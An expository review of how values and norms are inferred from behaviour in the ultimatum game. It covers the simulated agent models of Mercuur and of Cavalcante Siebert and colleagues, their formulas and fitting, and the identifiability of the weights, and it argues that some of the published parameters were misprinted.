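# Inferring a person's values and norms from behaviour

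## What it means to infer a person's values and norms

Value inference is the attempt to work out what people find important, and how much, from what they do. It matters in artificial intelligence because software that acts on a person's behalf should act on that person's values, which it must first infer. Suppose a player in a bargaining experiment has 1,000 units of money to divide with a stranger and demands 600 for herself. The stranger can accept the remaining 400 or refuse, in which case neither gets anything. She may have asked for 600 because she cares somewhat more about money than about an even split. She may have no firm view of her own and believe that people in her position normally ask for 60%. Or she may want as much money as she can get and have learned from past refusals that higher demands would not earn her more. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values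 and Norms in Social Simulation*, built computer models of all three kinds of player.

Each explanation fits her demand of 600, but a program that bargains for her with new people next week would need to know which one is right. If she only wants money, the program should ask for nearly everything from an opponent who cannot refuse. If she follows custom, it should find out what the new people regard as customary. If she likes a moderately uneven split for its own sake, it should demand about the same amount whatever their customs are and whether or not the opponent can refuse.

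### Values, norms and weights

A value is something a person finds important in life, such as wealth or fairness, and it guides choices across many situations. Much of the work on value inference uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account of values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists six features of values: they are beliefs strongly tied to feeling, they refer to desirable goals, they hold across situations (honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends), they serve as standards for judging actions and people, they are ordered by importance, and their relative importance guides what people do. The last feature makes inference hard. Going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure and independence, so it reflects a trade-off among several values, not just the strength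 of one.

Schwartz sorts values into ten broad types. Wealth falls under power, while equality and social justice, the items closest to fairness, fall under universalism. Schwartz (2022) places power and universalism on opposite sides of a circle because actions that pursue one tend to conflict with the other. According to Mercuur and colleagues, survey respondents who rate wealth highly are more likely to rate fairness low, which fits this arrangement.

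A norm is what a person perceives others to do or to expect in a given situation. Mercuur and colleagues break it into four parts: whom it applies to, what action it concerns, whether that action is permitted, required or forbidden, and under what conditions. Their example is the norm that proposers should demand 60% of the money in a one-round game. Because norms depend on perception, a player can follow a norm that most people neither obey nor expect, and two players with different experiences can hold different norms about the same game.

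Values are abstract and fairly constant, while norms are concrete and tied to a situation. A player who cares about wealth in the first round presumably still does in the tenth, but her idea of what others expect may have changed with every reply she received. Values and norms can also conflict. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who copies her colleagues by working overtime, although it goes against her own values. The research that Mercuur and colleagues review shows that both values and norms have some connection with behaviour. In one large study, values predicted 15 different actions in every country, though the correlation between values and actions is generally weak. Perceived norms accounted on average for 34% of the variation in what people intended to do.

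A value is also more than a preference between two options. That a player prefers a 600–400 split to an even one is a fact about how she ranks outcomes, and it leaves open why she ranks them so. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, make the difference exact. They define a preference between two states of the world with respect to a named value, as a number from −1 to 1. Moving from an even split to 600–400 would score above zero with respect to wealth and below zero with respect to fairness, and her overall preference depends on how she combines the two. (Sierra and colleagues use "norm" for something else, a rule that changes what actions lead to, such as a 20% income tax.)

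Combining values and norms requires weights, which are numbers for how much each value or norm counts in a person's decisions. A weight is sometimes called a "preference towards a value". Getting from weights to an action also requires a decision model, the assumed rule by which weights, beliefs and circumstances produce what the person does. A very simple rule takes a weighted average of the demand that a player's own values favour and the demand that she believes others expect. A player whose values favour 700, who thinks others expect 500 and who gives both equal weight will demand 600. So will a player whose values favour 600 and who ignores expectations. Inference means working backwards from the demand to what produced it, and here a demand of 600 fits both players.

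### Why learn values instead of writing them down

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that designers can write values into a program instead of having it infer them, because values and norms differ so much between people and cultures that precise rules for them are difficult or even impossible to write. Goals can be hard to specify for a machine even when they don't involve values. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) note that a designer can score a chess win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but has no obvious formula for how well a table has been cleaned or an egg scrambled. A formula for fairness is unlikely to be easier to write.

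Another alternative is to ask people about their values, as psychologists have done for decades. Schwartz's survey, for example, has people rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, consider questionnaires insufficient because the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical and do not match what people do in real life. A person may rank freedom above safety in general but reverse the order during a pandemic, and a survey that doesn't specify a context would not capture that change. People may also have little to report, since according to Schwartz they are rarely conscious of how values influence their everyday decisions and tend to notice their values only when an action brings two of them into conflict.

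The wording of questions also causes problems. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short test that classifies people as materialist or post-materialist by the goals they choose for their country. Clarke and colleagues found in 1999 that replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people were classified as materialist. Whether the number rose or fell depended on whether the country was suffering from inflation or unemployment. Schwartz adds that people with quite different values can give the same answer. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant and open-minded, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control.

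This last objection also applies to behaviour. Observing what people do avoids hypothetical questions, but an act can have as many motives behind it as a questionnaire answer. Schwartz's remedy was a better questionnaire that asks directly how important each value is. Liscio and colleagues prefer to observe actions together with the justifications people give for them.

They also place the problem within a larger task of three steps. Identification means finding out which values are relevant in a context. Estimation means working out how each person ranks or weighs those values, which gives that person's value system. Aggregation combines many people's value systems into one for a group. If a government wanted pandemic rules that fit its citizens' values, it would have to establish that freedom and safety are at stake, estimate how each citizen trades one against the other, and settle on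 a compromise. The compromise depends on an ethical choice, since the value system closest to the majority can differ from the one that minimizes the distance to the most dissatisfied citizen's. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues address estimation in their research on the ultimatum game, naming the values in advance and studying one person at a time.

### The ultimatum game

The bargaining experiment in the opening example is the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. Two players bargain over a fixed sum, the "pie". The proposer demands a part of it and leaves the rest to the responder. Both get their shares if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder rejects. In the version that Mercuur and colleagues and later Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues used, 16 proposers and 16 responders play several rounds over a pie of 1,000. Players keep the same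 role but meet a different, anonymous partner every round.

Economists became interested in the game because people do not play it as the standard model of self-interest predicts. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who foresees this should demand almost everything. Real responders turn down offers as high as 40% of the money. They may do so out of fairness, because they have learned that refusing leads later proposers to offer more, or to build a reputation as a tough player, though anonymity makes a reputation hard to build in this version.

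Mercuur and colleagues took their data on how people play from a 2011 meta-analysis by Cooper and Dutcher. They obtained the records of five of its six studies, 5,950 demands and replies in all. In the first round, based on a subset of 310, proposers demanded 562 on average, with a standard deviation of 129, and responders accepted about 81% of demands. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that by the tenth round the average demand had risen to 584 and acceptance to about 87%.

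A demand of 600 is therefore ordinary, less than a third of a standard deviation above the first-round mean. It also leaves the responder 400, a share that people have been known to refuse, so a purely selfish proposer might well ask for no more, for fear of refusal. The pooled figures describe only how a group plays, so inferring one player's motives requires looking at how her own demands vary from round to round as the replies come in.

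### From actions back to a reward

The best-known general method for this kind of problem is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, which is a score its designers assign to situations and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. Ng and Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The method makes the substantial assumption that the person chooses, over time, whatever she expects to bring the most reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common version in which the reward is a weighted sum, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …, where each φ measures one feature of taking action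 a in situation s and each w is that feature's weight. For drivers, the features might be distance, traffic and scenery. The program searches for weights such that someone maximising the reward would, on average, accumulate as much of each feature as the observed person did. Usually more than one reward function fits the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a system that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, the largest published real-world use they know of.

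A program could also copy a person's behaviour without inferring a reward. Once it has seen enough pairs of situations and actions, it can predict what the person will do next without assuming that she is pursuing anything. But its predictions may fail in situations unlike those in the records. Economists have long faced this choice in their models. Denmark taxes new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has rarely changed the rate much, so past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and used this to calculate how they would respond to taxes that nobody had tried. Estimating the weights a person places on different values could similarly help a program that has watched her bargain and must then act for her in a different situation.

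### The argument in five premises

The case for finding out a person's values by observation and then acting on them needs five premises.

1. **A few known values and norms drive the behaviour.** In the ultimatum game these would be wealth, fairness and the demand that the player thinks others expect. Nothing left off the list makes much difference to what she does.

2. **The behaviour singles out one set of weights.** If two or more sets fit the observed demands equally well, the result is ambiguous. Weights are identifiable if enough data of the given kind would fix them uniquely, provided that the decision model is right.

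3. **The decision model is close enough to the truth.** The program has to assume some rule that leads from weights to actions. A mismatch between that rule and the way the person really decides is a misspecification, and the premise is that any misspecification is too small to matter.

4. **The weights last and carry over to new situations.** What the program learned from twenty rounds with strangers still describes the player next year, and describes her when she negotiates a salary.

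5. **Acting on the weights serves the person.** The importance that her conduct gives to wealth, fairness and other people's expectations is the importance she would want a program to give them on her behalf.

The first three premises would let a program recover the weights, and the other two would justify using them. It is hard to test any premise alone with a real player, because nobody has an independent record of her true weights to check an estimate against. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore replaced the player with a simulated human agent, a computer model whose values, weights and decision rule they had set themselves. They could then check how often its demands were consistent with only one set of weights.

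## A simulated person who weighs values against norms

Mercuur and colleagues tested whether computer players that act on values and norms bargain the way people do. They built four populations of players and compared them with human records in two ways. First, they let the players interact until their behaviour settled, and compared the result with what people do in the first round of an experiment. This comparison assumes that people bring habits to the laboratory from similar dealings elsewhere, so a good model should arrive at the same habits by itself. Second, they started the players from the human first-round figures and checked whether rounds 2 to 10 went as they do with people. They judged the match by the 95% confidence interval around the human averages, which in the first round runs from 547 to 576 for the demand and from 76% to 85% for the acceptance rate.

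### Four populations of players

One population consisted of learning money-maximisers. Each proposer keeps a score for every tenth of the pie, picks a demand with a probability proportional to that demand's score, and adds the money it earns to the same score. Responders learn in the same way how high a demand to accept. In the best-fitting version the starting scores add up to only 15, so a player that has earned 600 once will repeat that demand with a probability of about 98%. The average demand was 551, close to the human figure, but the demands were twice as spread out as human ones (a standard deviation of 259 against 129), and responders accepted only 60% of them. These proposers ask for moderate shares because responders refuse so often, but real proposers do so even though responders accept about four demands in five. In later rounds the averages stayed outside the human intervals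 at every setting tried.

Players in the second population act only on their values. Each has a fixed difference between the importance of wealth and the importance of fairness, drawn from a normal distribution. Mercuur and colleagues found that a mean of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.14 best reproduced human play. The average demand was then 561 and the acceptance rate 82%, both within the human intervals. This match is limited evidence for the model, because they adjusted these two numbers to match two averages. These players also never learn, so they can't reproduce any change between rounds.

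The third population follows norms alone. A responder treats the average demand it has seen as the most it should accept. A proposer aims halfway between the lowest demand it has seen refused and the highest it has seen accepted. Starting from random behaviour, the players settled on an average demand of 494 and an acceptance rate of 50%. Other starting points could raise demands to the human level, but acceptance always drifted to either 50% or 100%. When Mercuur and colleagues started these players from human first-round behaviour, the proposers' demands closely followed the human ones over the next nine rounds.

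The fourth population mixes players who always follow their values with players who always follow norms. Mercuur and colleagues took this idea from Finlay and Trafimow's review of 30 kinds of behaviour, in which some people acted mainly on their attitudes and others mainly on norms. In the first round, demands stayed realistic with up to half of the players following norms, but acceptance stayed realistic only with very few norm-followers. Over ten rounds, a population with about 10 norm-followers among its 32 players had most of its averages within the human intervals. None of the other three populations did as well on both demands and replies.

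No mixture reproduced human play completely. Proposers behaved most like humans when a large majority of the players followed norms, and responders did when a majority followed values. Mercuur and colleagues warn against concluding that people propose from norms and respond from values, because demands were also higher in the runs with many norm-followers, and higher demands alone could lower acceptance.

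### Where the responders go wrong

The responders were the weakest part of these models. Human acceptance dips slightly in the early rounds and rises after the fifth. Among simulated norm-followers, acceptance falls to about half right after the first round, because each responder has seen only one demand and about half of the next demands exceed it. In the mixed population, acceptance falls less but doesn't rise later. The learning money-maximisers showed some of the human rises and falls, though their averages were wrong throughout.

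Cooper and Dutcher (2011), whose *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* supplied the human records, found that with experience people accept high offers more often and refuse low offers more often. They also found that a person is less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one was larger. A responder who goes by the average demand so far would react in the same direction, since a generous offer lowers that average and makes the next offer look worse. So the norm rule seems to get the direction of this effect right but make responders refuse far too often. Cooper and Dutcher concluded that preferences for reciprocity, the wish to repay kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, fit the data best. None of the four populations has these preferences.

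*Agents with Values and Norms in the Ultimatum Game*, the note released with the 2019 model's code, says that explaining how much money people accept will eventually require a more realistic theory, and suggests one that explains when people use norms instead of values.

### The demand that values favour

In the mixed population, each player has either values or norms, but a profiling agent, the program that tries to recover a player's weights, is meant to find out how one person combines the two. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore built a simulated human agent that uses both. They described it by two numbers that stay constant through all 20 rounds. The first, *di*, is the difference between the importance the agent gives to wealth and the importance it gives to fairness. The second, *vw*, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the weight the agent gives its own values relative to norms.

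An agent gives wealth an importance of 1 + 0.5*di* and fairness an importance of 1 − 0.5*di*. If *di* is 0, both have an importance of 1. If *di* is 1, wealth has an importance of 1.5 and fairness 0.5.

The model also needs a measure of how well a demand *d* serves each value when the pie is *P*. For wealth it is the share demanded, *d*/*P*. For fairness it is

F(d) = 1 − |0.5P − d| / 0.5P

which equals 1 at an even split and falls to 0 when either player gets everything. A demand of 600 from a pie of 1,000 thus scores 0.6 on wealth and 0.8 on fairness. The utility of a demand combines the scores with the importances:

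u(d) = −(1 + 0.5di) / (d/P + 0.5) − (1 − 0.5di) / (F(d) + 0.5)

The agent calculates this for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the number with the highest utility is its value demand.

Both terms of the formula are penalties, and each shrinks as the demand serves its value better. Because the scores are in the denominators, an improvement matters most when a value is badly served. An agent with a *di* of 0 therefore demands slightly more than half, although wealth and fairness matter equally to it. An even split serves fairness fully and wealth only half, so demanding slightly more reduces the wealth penalty by more than it increases the fairness penalty. The utility is highest at a demand of 525, where it is −1.6653, compared with −1.6667 at 500 and −1.6783 at 600. Other values of *di* give the following demands.

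| *di* | Importance of wealth | Importance of fairness | Value demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 500 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 525 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 631 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 743 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 881 |
| 1.79 | 1.895 | 0.105 | 1,000 |

No agent's values favour a demand below 500, because up to that point a higher demand is both more profitable and fairer. Any *di* under about −0.12 gives a value demand of exactly 500, so an agent that cares slightly more about fairness than wealth makes the same value demand as one that cares almost only about fairness.

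Mercuur and colleagues chose the division over a plain weighted sum of the two scores because human demands vary gradually. Above an even split, the weighted sum is a straight line, so an agent using it would demand 500 whenever *di* is below two thirds and the whole 1,000 whenever it is above.

The formula for fairness given here is the one from 2019. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues print it without the "1 −", both in their preprint and in the published chapter. This must be a slip. Without those symbols an even split would score 0 on fairness and a completely one-sided split would score 1, and every agent with a *di* between −2 and 2 would demand the whole pie. The simulation itself probably used the right formula. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that *di* makes a difference to demands only between −0.15 and 1.79, and the correct formula does reach the whole pie at 1.79. (The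 lower end works out at −0.12, which is close.)

### The demand that others seem to expect

Proposers never see what other proposers do, so the agent has to infer the norm from the replies it gets. It treats a refusal as a sign that the demand was higher than people expect, and an acceptance as a sign that it wasn't. Its norm demand is the midpoint between the lowest refused demand and the highest accepted one. If responders have accepted 550 and refused 650, the norm demand is 600.

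The midpoint rule needs at least one reply of each kind. In the 2019 model, players without a norm acted at random. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues replaced this with three special cases:

- With no replies yet, the agent draws its norm demand from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of human first-round demands, 561.8 and 128.9. It doesn't remember this number afterwards.
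- With refusals only, it takes the midpoint between the lowest refused demand and half the pie.
- With acceptances only, it takes the midpoint between the highest accepted demand and the whole pie.

If the responder refuses a proposer's first demand of 560, the proposer lowers its norm demand only to 530, but if the responder accepts, the proposer raises it sharply, to 780.

One unusually tolerant responder can also raise the agent's norm demand for the rest of the game, because the lowest refused demand can only go down as rounds pass and the highest accepted demand can only go up.

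### Putting the two together

The agent's actual demand is a weighted average:

demand = vw × value demand + (1 − vw) × norm demand

Suppose an agent with a *di* of 0.5, a value demand of 631 and a *vw* of 0.5 draws a norm demand of 569 in the first round. It then asks for 600. If the responder accepts, the norm demand rises to 800 and the next demand is about 715. If the second responder refuses that, the norm demand drops to about 658, halfway between 600 and 715, and the third demand is about 644. If the first responder instead refuses 600, the norm demand becomes 550 and the second demand is about 590.

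The norm part causes all the changes from round to round, while the value part pulls every demand towards 631. If *vw* were 1, the agent would demand 631 in every round, whatever the replies. Its *di* would have no effect on what it did if *vw* were 0, so nobody could learn *di* from its demands.

Responders use the same kind of average to set the highest demand they will accept. The norm part is the average of the demands they have met, as in 2019.

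### Fitting the agents to human play

The formulas don't specify the values of *di* and *vw* in a realistic population. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues assumed each number follows a normal distribution across agents and looked for the means and standard deviations that brought the simulation closest to human play. They ran every setting with up to 30 random seeds, averaged the results, and chose the setting with the smallest normalised error, 11.0, across five measures in rounds 1 and 10.

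| Measure | People, round 1 | Agents, round 1 | People, round 10 | Agents, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average demand | 561.8 | 557.9 | 584.2 | 646.8 |
| Standard deviation of demands | 128.9 | 91.1 | 98.7 | 90.9 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.806 | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.923 |
| Standard deviation of acceptance | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of value demands | 128.9 (postulated) | 109.2 | 122.5 (postulated) | 109.2 |

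Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this fairly close to human play. The first-round averages are close, partly because the agents draw their first norm demand from the human distribution. But the agents' average demand rises by 89 between the first and tenth rounds, about four times the human rise of 22. The rule for proposers who have met only acceptances is a likely cause, because it moves their demand halfway to the whole pie and most first demands are accepted.

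The table also contains less evidence than its ten comparisons suggest. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues assumed the human spread of value demands, rather than measuring it, so that agents would differ in their values. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no reply follows almost entirely from the acceptance rate. That leaves six human figures, three for each round, to which they fitted four parameters.

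In both the preprint and the published chapter, the best-fitting *di* has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the best-fitting *vw* has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14. The two pairs seem to have been swapped. A mean of −0.6 makes no sense for *vw*, a weight that runs from 0 to 1, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say they searched within that range. For *di*, however, −0.6 and 1.14 are almost exactly what Mercuur and colleagues had found. The reported spread of value demands also suggests a swap. If *di* has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14, the value demands have a standard deviation of about 111, near the 109.2 in the table. The printed figures would give about 54.

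With the pairs as printed, the typical agent cares more about wealth than fairness and gives its own values a negative weight. In the corrected version, with the pairs exchanged, the typical agent leans towards fairness and weighs values and norms equally. About two thirds of the agents then have a *di* so low that their value demand is exactly 500.

The description of the responders doesn't quite fit the results either. If responders set their limits with the formula proposers use for their demands, the limits should on average be about as high as the demands, and responders should refuse roughly half of the demands. But the table shows acceptance rates of 88% and 92%. Perhaps the simulated responders kept the 2019 rule for values, under which a player accepts if the money left to it gives more utility than a refusal. The rule treats a refusal as perfectly fair but worth no money. It produced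 an acceptance rate of 82% in the earlier model.

### What the model takes for granted

The agent has only two values, wealth and fairness. Mercuur and colleagues call this choice an educated guess, based on how economists usually discuss the game. The model has to represent someone who likes winning or enjoys being generous to strangers as a mixture of the two, which can describe that person poorly. For example, no *di* fits a proposer who would happily leave the stranger 700, because the lowest demand based on values is 500.

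The two values are also perfectly opposed, so fairness loses whatever importance wealth gains. Surveys show only a negative correlation between them, but Mercuur and colleagues made it perfect to keep the model simple. This simplification has a limited effect because only the ratio between the two importances affects the value demand. A person who cares intensely about both wealth and fairness would ask for the same amount as one who cares mildly about both. However, the first person might be readier to defy a norm, which the model cannot express unless her *vw* is also high.

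The agent's weights don't change during the game, so a run of refusals alters its idea of what others expect but not how much it cares about money or fairness. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list this stability of values as one limitation of their study.

The agent's choices also have no noise. Apart from the random draw in the first round and some rounding, the same weights and replies always lead to the same demand. A person might misremember an earlier reply, pick a round number or try something on a whim. In the model, every change in demand has a reason, which makes the agent's behaviour much easier to interpret than a human player's.

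Finally, the agent doesn't plan. It never estimates how likely a responder is to refuse or what a refusal would cost. An agent with a *di* of 1.79 and a *vw* of 1 demands all 1,000 in every round, even after 19 refusals, although a refused demand earns it nothing. Replies affect its decisions only through the norm, so any caution it learns from refusals counts as respect for what others expect, whereas a real proposer might be just as cautious for fear of ending up with nothing.

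### Why matching the averages proves little about individuals

Even a perfect match with the human averages would not show how any one person decides. Suppose everyone's values favour a demand of 500 and the norm is 620. The average demand is 560 if half the players follow their values and half follow the norm, but it is also 560 if every player gives values and norms equal weight. The spread of demands differs between these two groups, but a modeller can compensate by letting values vary more from player to player. The 2019 mixture resembles the first group and the 2020 agents resemble the second. Both come close to the human averages in the first round, although they represent a single player's decision differently.

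Distributions with similar means and standard deviations can also have different shapes. Mercuur and colleagues describe human demands as normally distributed. With a mean of 562 and a standard deviation of 129, nearly a third of such demands would be below 500, but no agent's values ever lead it to demand less than 500. The value demands in the 2020 population are concentrated at exactly 500 and become less frequent above it. Their mean is about 556 and their standard deviation about 110, so comparing only these two figures would hardly reveal the difference in shape.

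*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) provides direct evidence that group fits can mislead. In the study, the same people played four games, including the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. The researchers measured each person's inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes described by two numbers, and tested whether it predicted behaviour across the games. It had predictive power for the group as a whole but did less well for individuals. Their model differs from the one in the 2020 study, but it also reduces a person's concern for fairness to two numbers. The weaker individual predictions matter for a profiling agent because it works with individuals.

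Mercuur and colleagues suggest interviewing players about their reasons and using data on how values are distributed among real people to check the settings they obtained by fitting. They add that people may decide differently outside the laboratory, where the stakes are higher and conditions less stable. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did not test their agent against the choices of individual people.

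More recent simulations of the game replace the formulas with language models but still rely largely on group figures. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports that its players offered 41 of 100 on average in a single round, within the 40–50% range common in human experiments, and often refused low offers. Researchers can also instruct players to hold certain values, as in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), where some players get an altruistic, fairness-minded persona and others a neutral one. The researchers then know which value they tried to strengthen, but the persona doesn't specify a number for how much fairness counts against money.

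## Estimating the weights, and what to ask when several sets fit

The second premise of the argument is that a person's behaviour singles out one set of weights. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested it under very favourable conditions. Their profiling agent is given the exact rule by which the simulated human agent decides, and it observes that agent's demands and the replies to them. The only unknowns are two numbers, the simulated agent's *di* and *vw*. A program that watched a real person would also have to guess the rule, so it is unlikely to face less ambiguity.

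### Trying every combination

The profiling agent uses an exhaustive search, which means that it tries every pair of *di* and *vw* on a grid and keeps whatever fits best. For each pair it goes through the observed rounds, works out the norm demand from the replies that the player had received by then, and calculates what a player with those weights would have demanded. The error of a pair over *m* rounds is the average distance between these predictions and the real demands:

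error(di, vw) = (1/m) × Σ |predicted demand − observed demand|

The estimate is the pair with the smallest error. If several pairs tie, the estimate is ambiguous, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use the number of tied pairs as their measure of confidence.

They report searching *vw* from 0 to 1 and *di* from −0.15 to 1.79 in steps of 0.01, and testing 19,392 pairs. Those ranges would give 19,695 pairs (195 × 101). The reported number is 192 × 101, which means that the grid for *di* began at −0.12. This small difference affects how to read the results.

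An exhaustive search can't miss the best pair on its grid, so any tie comes from the data, not the search. But the method is practical only for small problems. Ten weights with 101 settings each would give about 10²⁰ combinations to try.

### One demand, more than seventy explanations

Suppose responders have so far accepted demands up to 550 and refused demands of 850 or more. The norm demand is the midpoint, 700. An agent with a *di* of 0.5 has a value demand of 631. If its *vw* is 0.6, it will demand 0.6 × 631 + 0.4 × 700, which rounds to 659.

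The profiling agent sees the demand of 659 and knows that the norm is 700. An agent that ignores norms (a *vw* of 1) and has a value demand of 659 would have asked for the same amount. So would an agent with a *vw* of 0.3 and a value demand of 563. More than 70 pairs of *vw* and value demand on the grid predict exactly 659.

The choice among them matters when the program has to bargain for this player elsewhere. In a group where people expect an even split, the real agent would demand 579. A program using the pair with a *vw* of 1 would still demand 659, and one using the pair with a *vw* of 0.3 would demand 519.

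A second observation removes most of the candidates. If the responder refuses 659, that becomes the lowest refused demand and the norm falls to 604.5. The agent then demands 620. An agent that ignores norms would have demanded 659 again, and one with a *vw* of 0.3 would have demanded 592. The table shows what four of the candidates predict after this refusal, and what they predict if the responder instead accepts 659, which raises the norm to 754.5.

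| *di* | *vw* | Value demand | Demand at a norm of 700 | Next demand after a refusal | Next demand after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 631 | 659 | 620 | 680 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 631 | 659 | 620 | 682 |
| 0.63 | 1.00 | 659 | 659 | 659 | 659 |
| 0.18 | 0.30 | 563 | 659 | 592 | 697 |

The profiling agent can also calculate the weights directly from the two demands. The value demand is the same in every round, so the change in the demand equals the change in the norm multiplied by 1 − *vw*. The norm fell by 95.5 and the demand by 39, so 1 − *vw* is about 0.41 and *vw* is about 0.59. Removing the norm's contribution from the first demand then gives a value demand of 631, which corresponds to a *di* of 0.5.

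The small error in *vw* comes from rounding. Because players demand whole numbers, pairs with a *vw* of 0.59 and 0.60 both predict demands of 659 and then 620, and the search would find them tied.

### When further demands do not help

This calculation needs two demands made under different norms. If the norm doesn't change, the player repeats her demand and the program learns nothing new from further observations. This can easily happen in the simulation, because responders accept most demands.

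Suppose an agent has a value demand of 500 and a *vw* of 0.8, and a responder accepts its first demand of 520. Having seen only acceptances, the agent moves its norm to 760, the midpoint between 520 and the whole pie, and asks for 552. If responders keep accepting, it asks for 555, 556, 556 and so on, while the norm rises to 778 and stops. A single refusal at that point would lower the norm to 556 and the demand to 511. The profiling agent could work out *vw* to the nearest hundredth from this drop of 45 in the demand.

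Even when the norm does move, rounding limits what the program can recover. Each demand can be off by up to half a unit, so the change between two demands can be off by up to a whole unit, and the estimate of *vw* by up to 1 divided by the change in the norm. If the norm moves by 10, the estimate can be off by up to 0.1. To narrow *vw* to a single step of the grid, the norm generally has to move by about 200. The value demand is harder still to recover when *vw* is small. At a *vw* of 0.05, half a unit of rounding in the demand corresponds to 10 units in the value demand, or about five steps of *di*.

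Some weights can't be determined from a player's behaviour. If her *vw* is 0, all 192 settings of *di* fit her behaviour equally well. If her value demand is 500, the program can't distinguish between settings of *di* below about −0.12.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes "experimental" unidentifiability, where the rewards would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, from "representational" unidentifiability, where they are only different ways of writing down the same preferences. The paper regards the representational kind as superficial and shows that an observer who can choose the environments can eliminate the experimental kind. A norm that has stopped moving is clearly an experimental problem. So is the value demand of 500, although no sequence of replies in the ultimatum game can solve it. The program would have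 to observe the player in a different game, such as one where she could gain something for herself only by giving up an even split she already has.

### A hundred simulated games

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ran the game 100 times with 20 rounds each and estimated the proposers' weights from different numbers of observed rounds. With one to four rounds, an average of 69.2 pairs fitted equally well. The share of estimates with a single best pair rose steeply up to the fourth round but then levelled off, and never averaged more than about 60%.

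The predictions, meanwhile, were almost perfect. After ten rounds the typical gap between predicted and observed demands was 0.082 on a pie of 1,000. It was very small even when the estimate rested on fewer than four rounds and dozens of pairs fitted. Predicting demands a player has already made is therefore no evidence that a program has found her weights. A test on real people would show only the good predictions, because nobody knows their true weights.

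The simulated human agent draws its first norm demand at random, so an observer couldn't know it. The errors are so small that either the profiling agent must have received this number or the estimates must have left out the first round.

A single best pair can also be wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues measure how well the estimates reproduce the demands and how many pairs tie, but they don't report how far the estimated weights were from the true ones, although they could have, because the agents were simulated. For an agent with a value demand of 500, the search can return a single pair and still be wrong about *di*, because the grid contains only one *di* with that value demand, −0.12. If the population settings were swapped in print, as seems likely, about two thirds of the agents have this value demand. If the grid had started at −0.15, four settings of *di* would have tied for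 every one of them.

(The results give another reason to believe in the swap. With the settings as printed, about 70% of the agents would have a *vw* of 0 or less. Unless the simulation changed or discarded these agents, nobody could recover their *di*, and no method could have produced a single best pair for most of the population.)

The count of tied pairs makes the ambiguity after ten rounds look worse than it is, though. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.021 for *di* and 0.008 for *vw*, or about two grid steps and one grid step. If these figures are averages over the agents, most of the remaining ties were between close neighbours, such as *vw* values of 0.59 and 0.60. Switching between those two values would change the demand of a player with a value demand of 631 by at most 7 units. After a single round the ties are more serious,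 since they can include *vw* values anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

### Taking the responder's seat

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which let the profiling agent interact with the player. In "ambiguity reduction by exploring the search space", the agent plays the responder in a side game whose outcome doesn't affect the real one. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Ask the player for her next demand, and add the answer and the current norm to the data.
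2. Run the search again, and stop if only one pair is left or the permitted number of interactions is used up.
3. Refuse the demand if it is lower than every demand refused so far, or if there have been no refusals.
4. Otherwise, accept it if it is higher than every demand accepted so far, or if there have been no acceptances.

(In the printed algorithm, the new demand comes from the estimated weights. This would add no information, and the text makes clear that the simulated human agent supplies the answer.)

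The replies in steps 3 and 4 are the ones that move the norm. In the worked example, where *vw* values of 0.59 and 0.60 are still tied, the profiling agent refuses the demand of 620. This lowers the norm to 585. The next demand is then 613 if *vw* is 0.60 and 612 if it is 0.59, which breaks the tie.

A weakness of the method is that each refusal tends to move the norm less than the one before. In the example, the norm goes from 700 to 604.5, 585 and then 581.5, because the player's demands get closer together as her own values keep them from falling. The order of the steps adds to this, since the program refuses every demand between the highest acceptance and the lowest refusal, and tries acceptances only when refusals no longer have any effect.

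### Asking what she would have demanded

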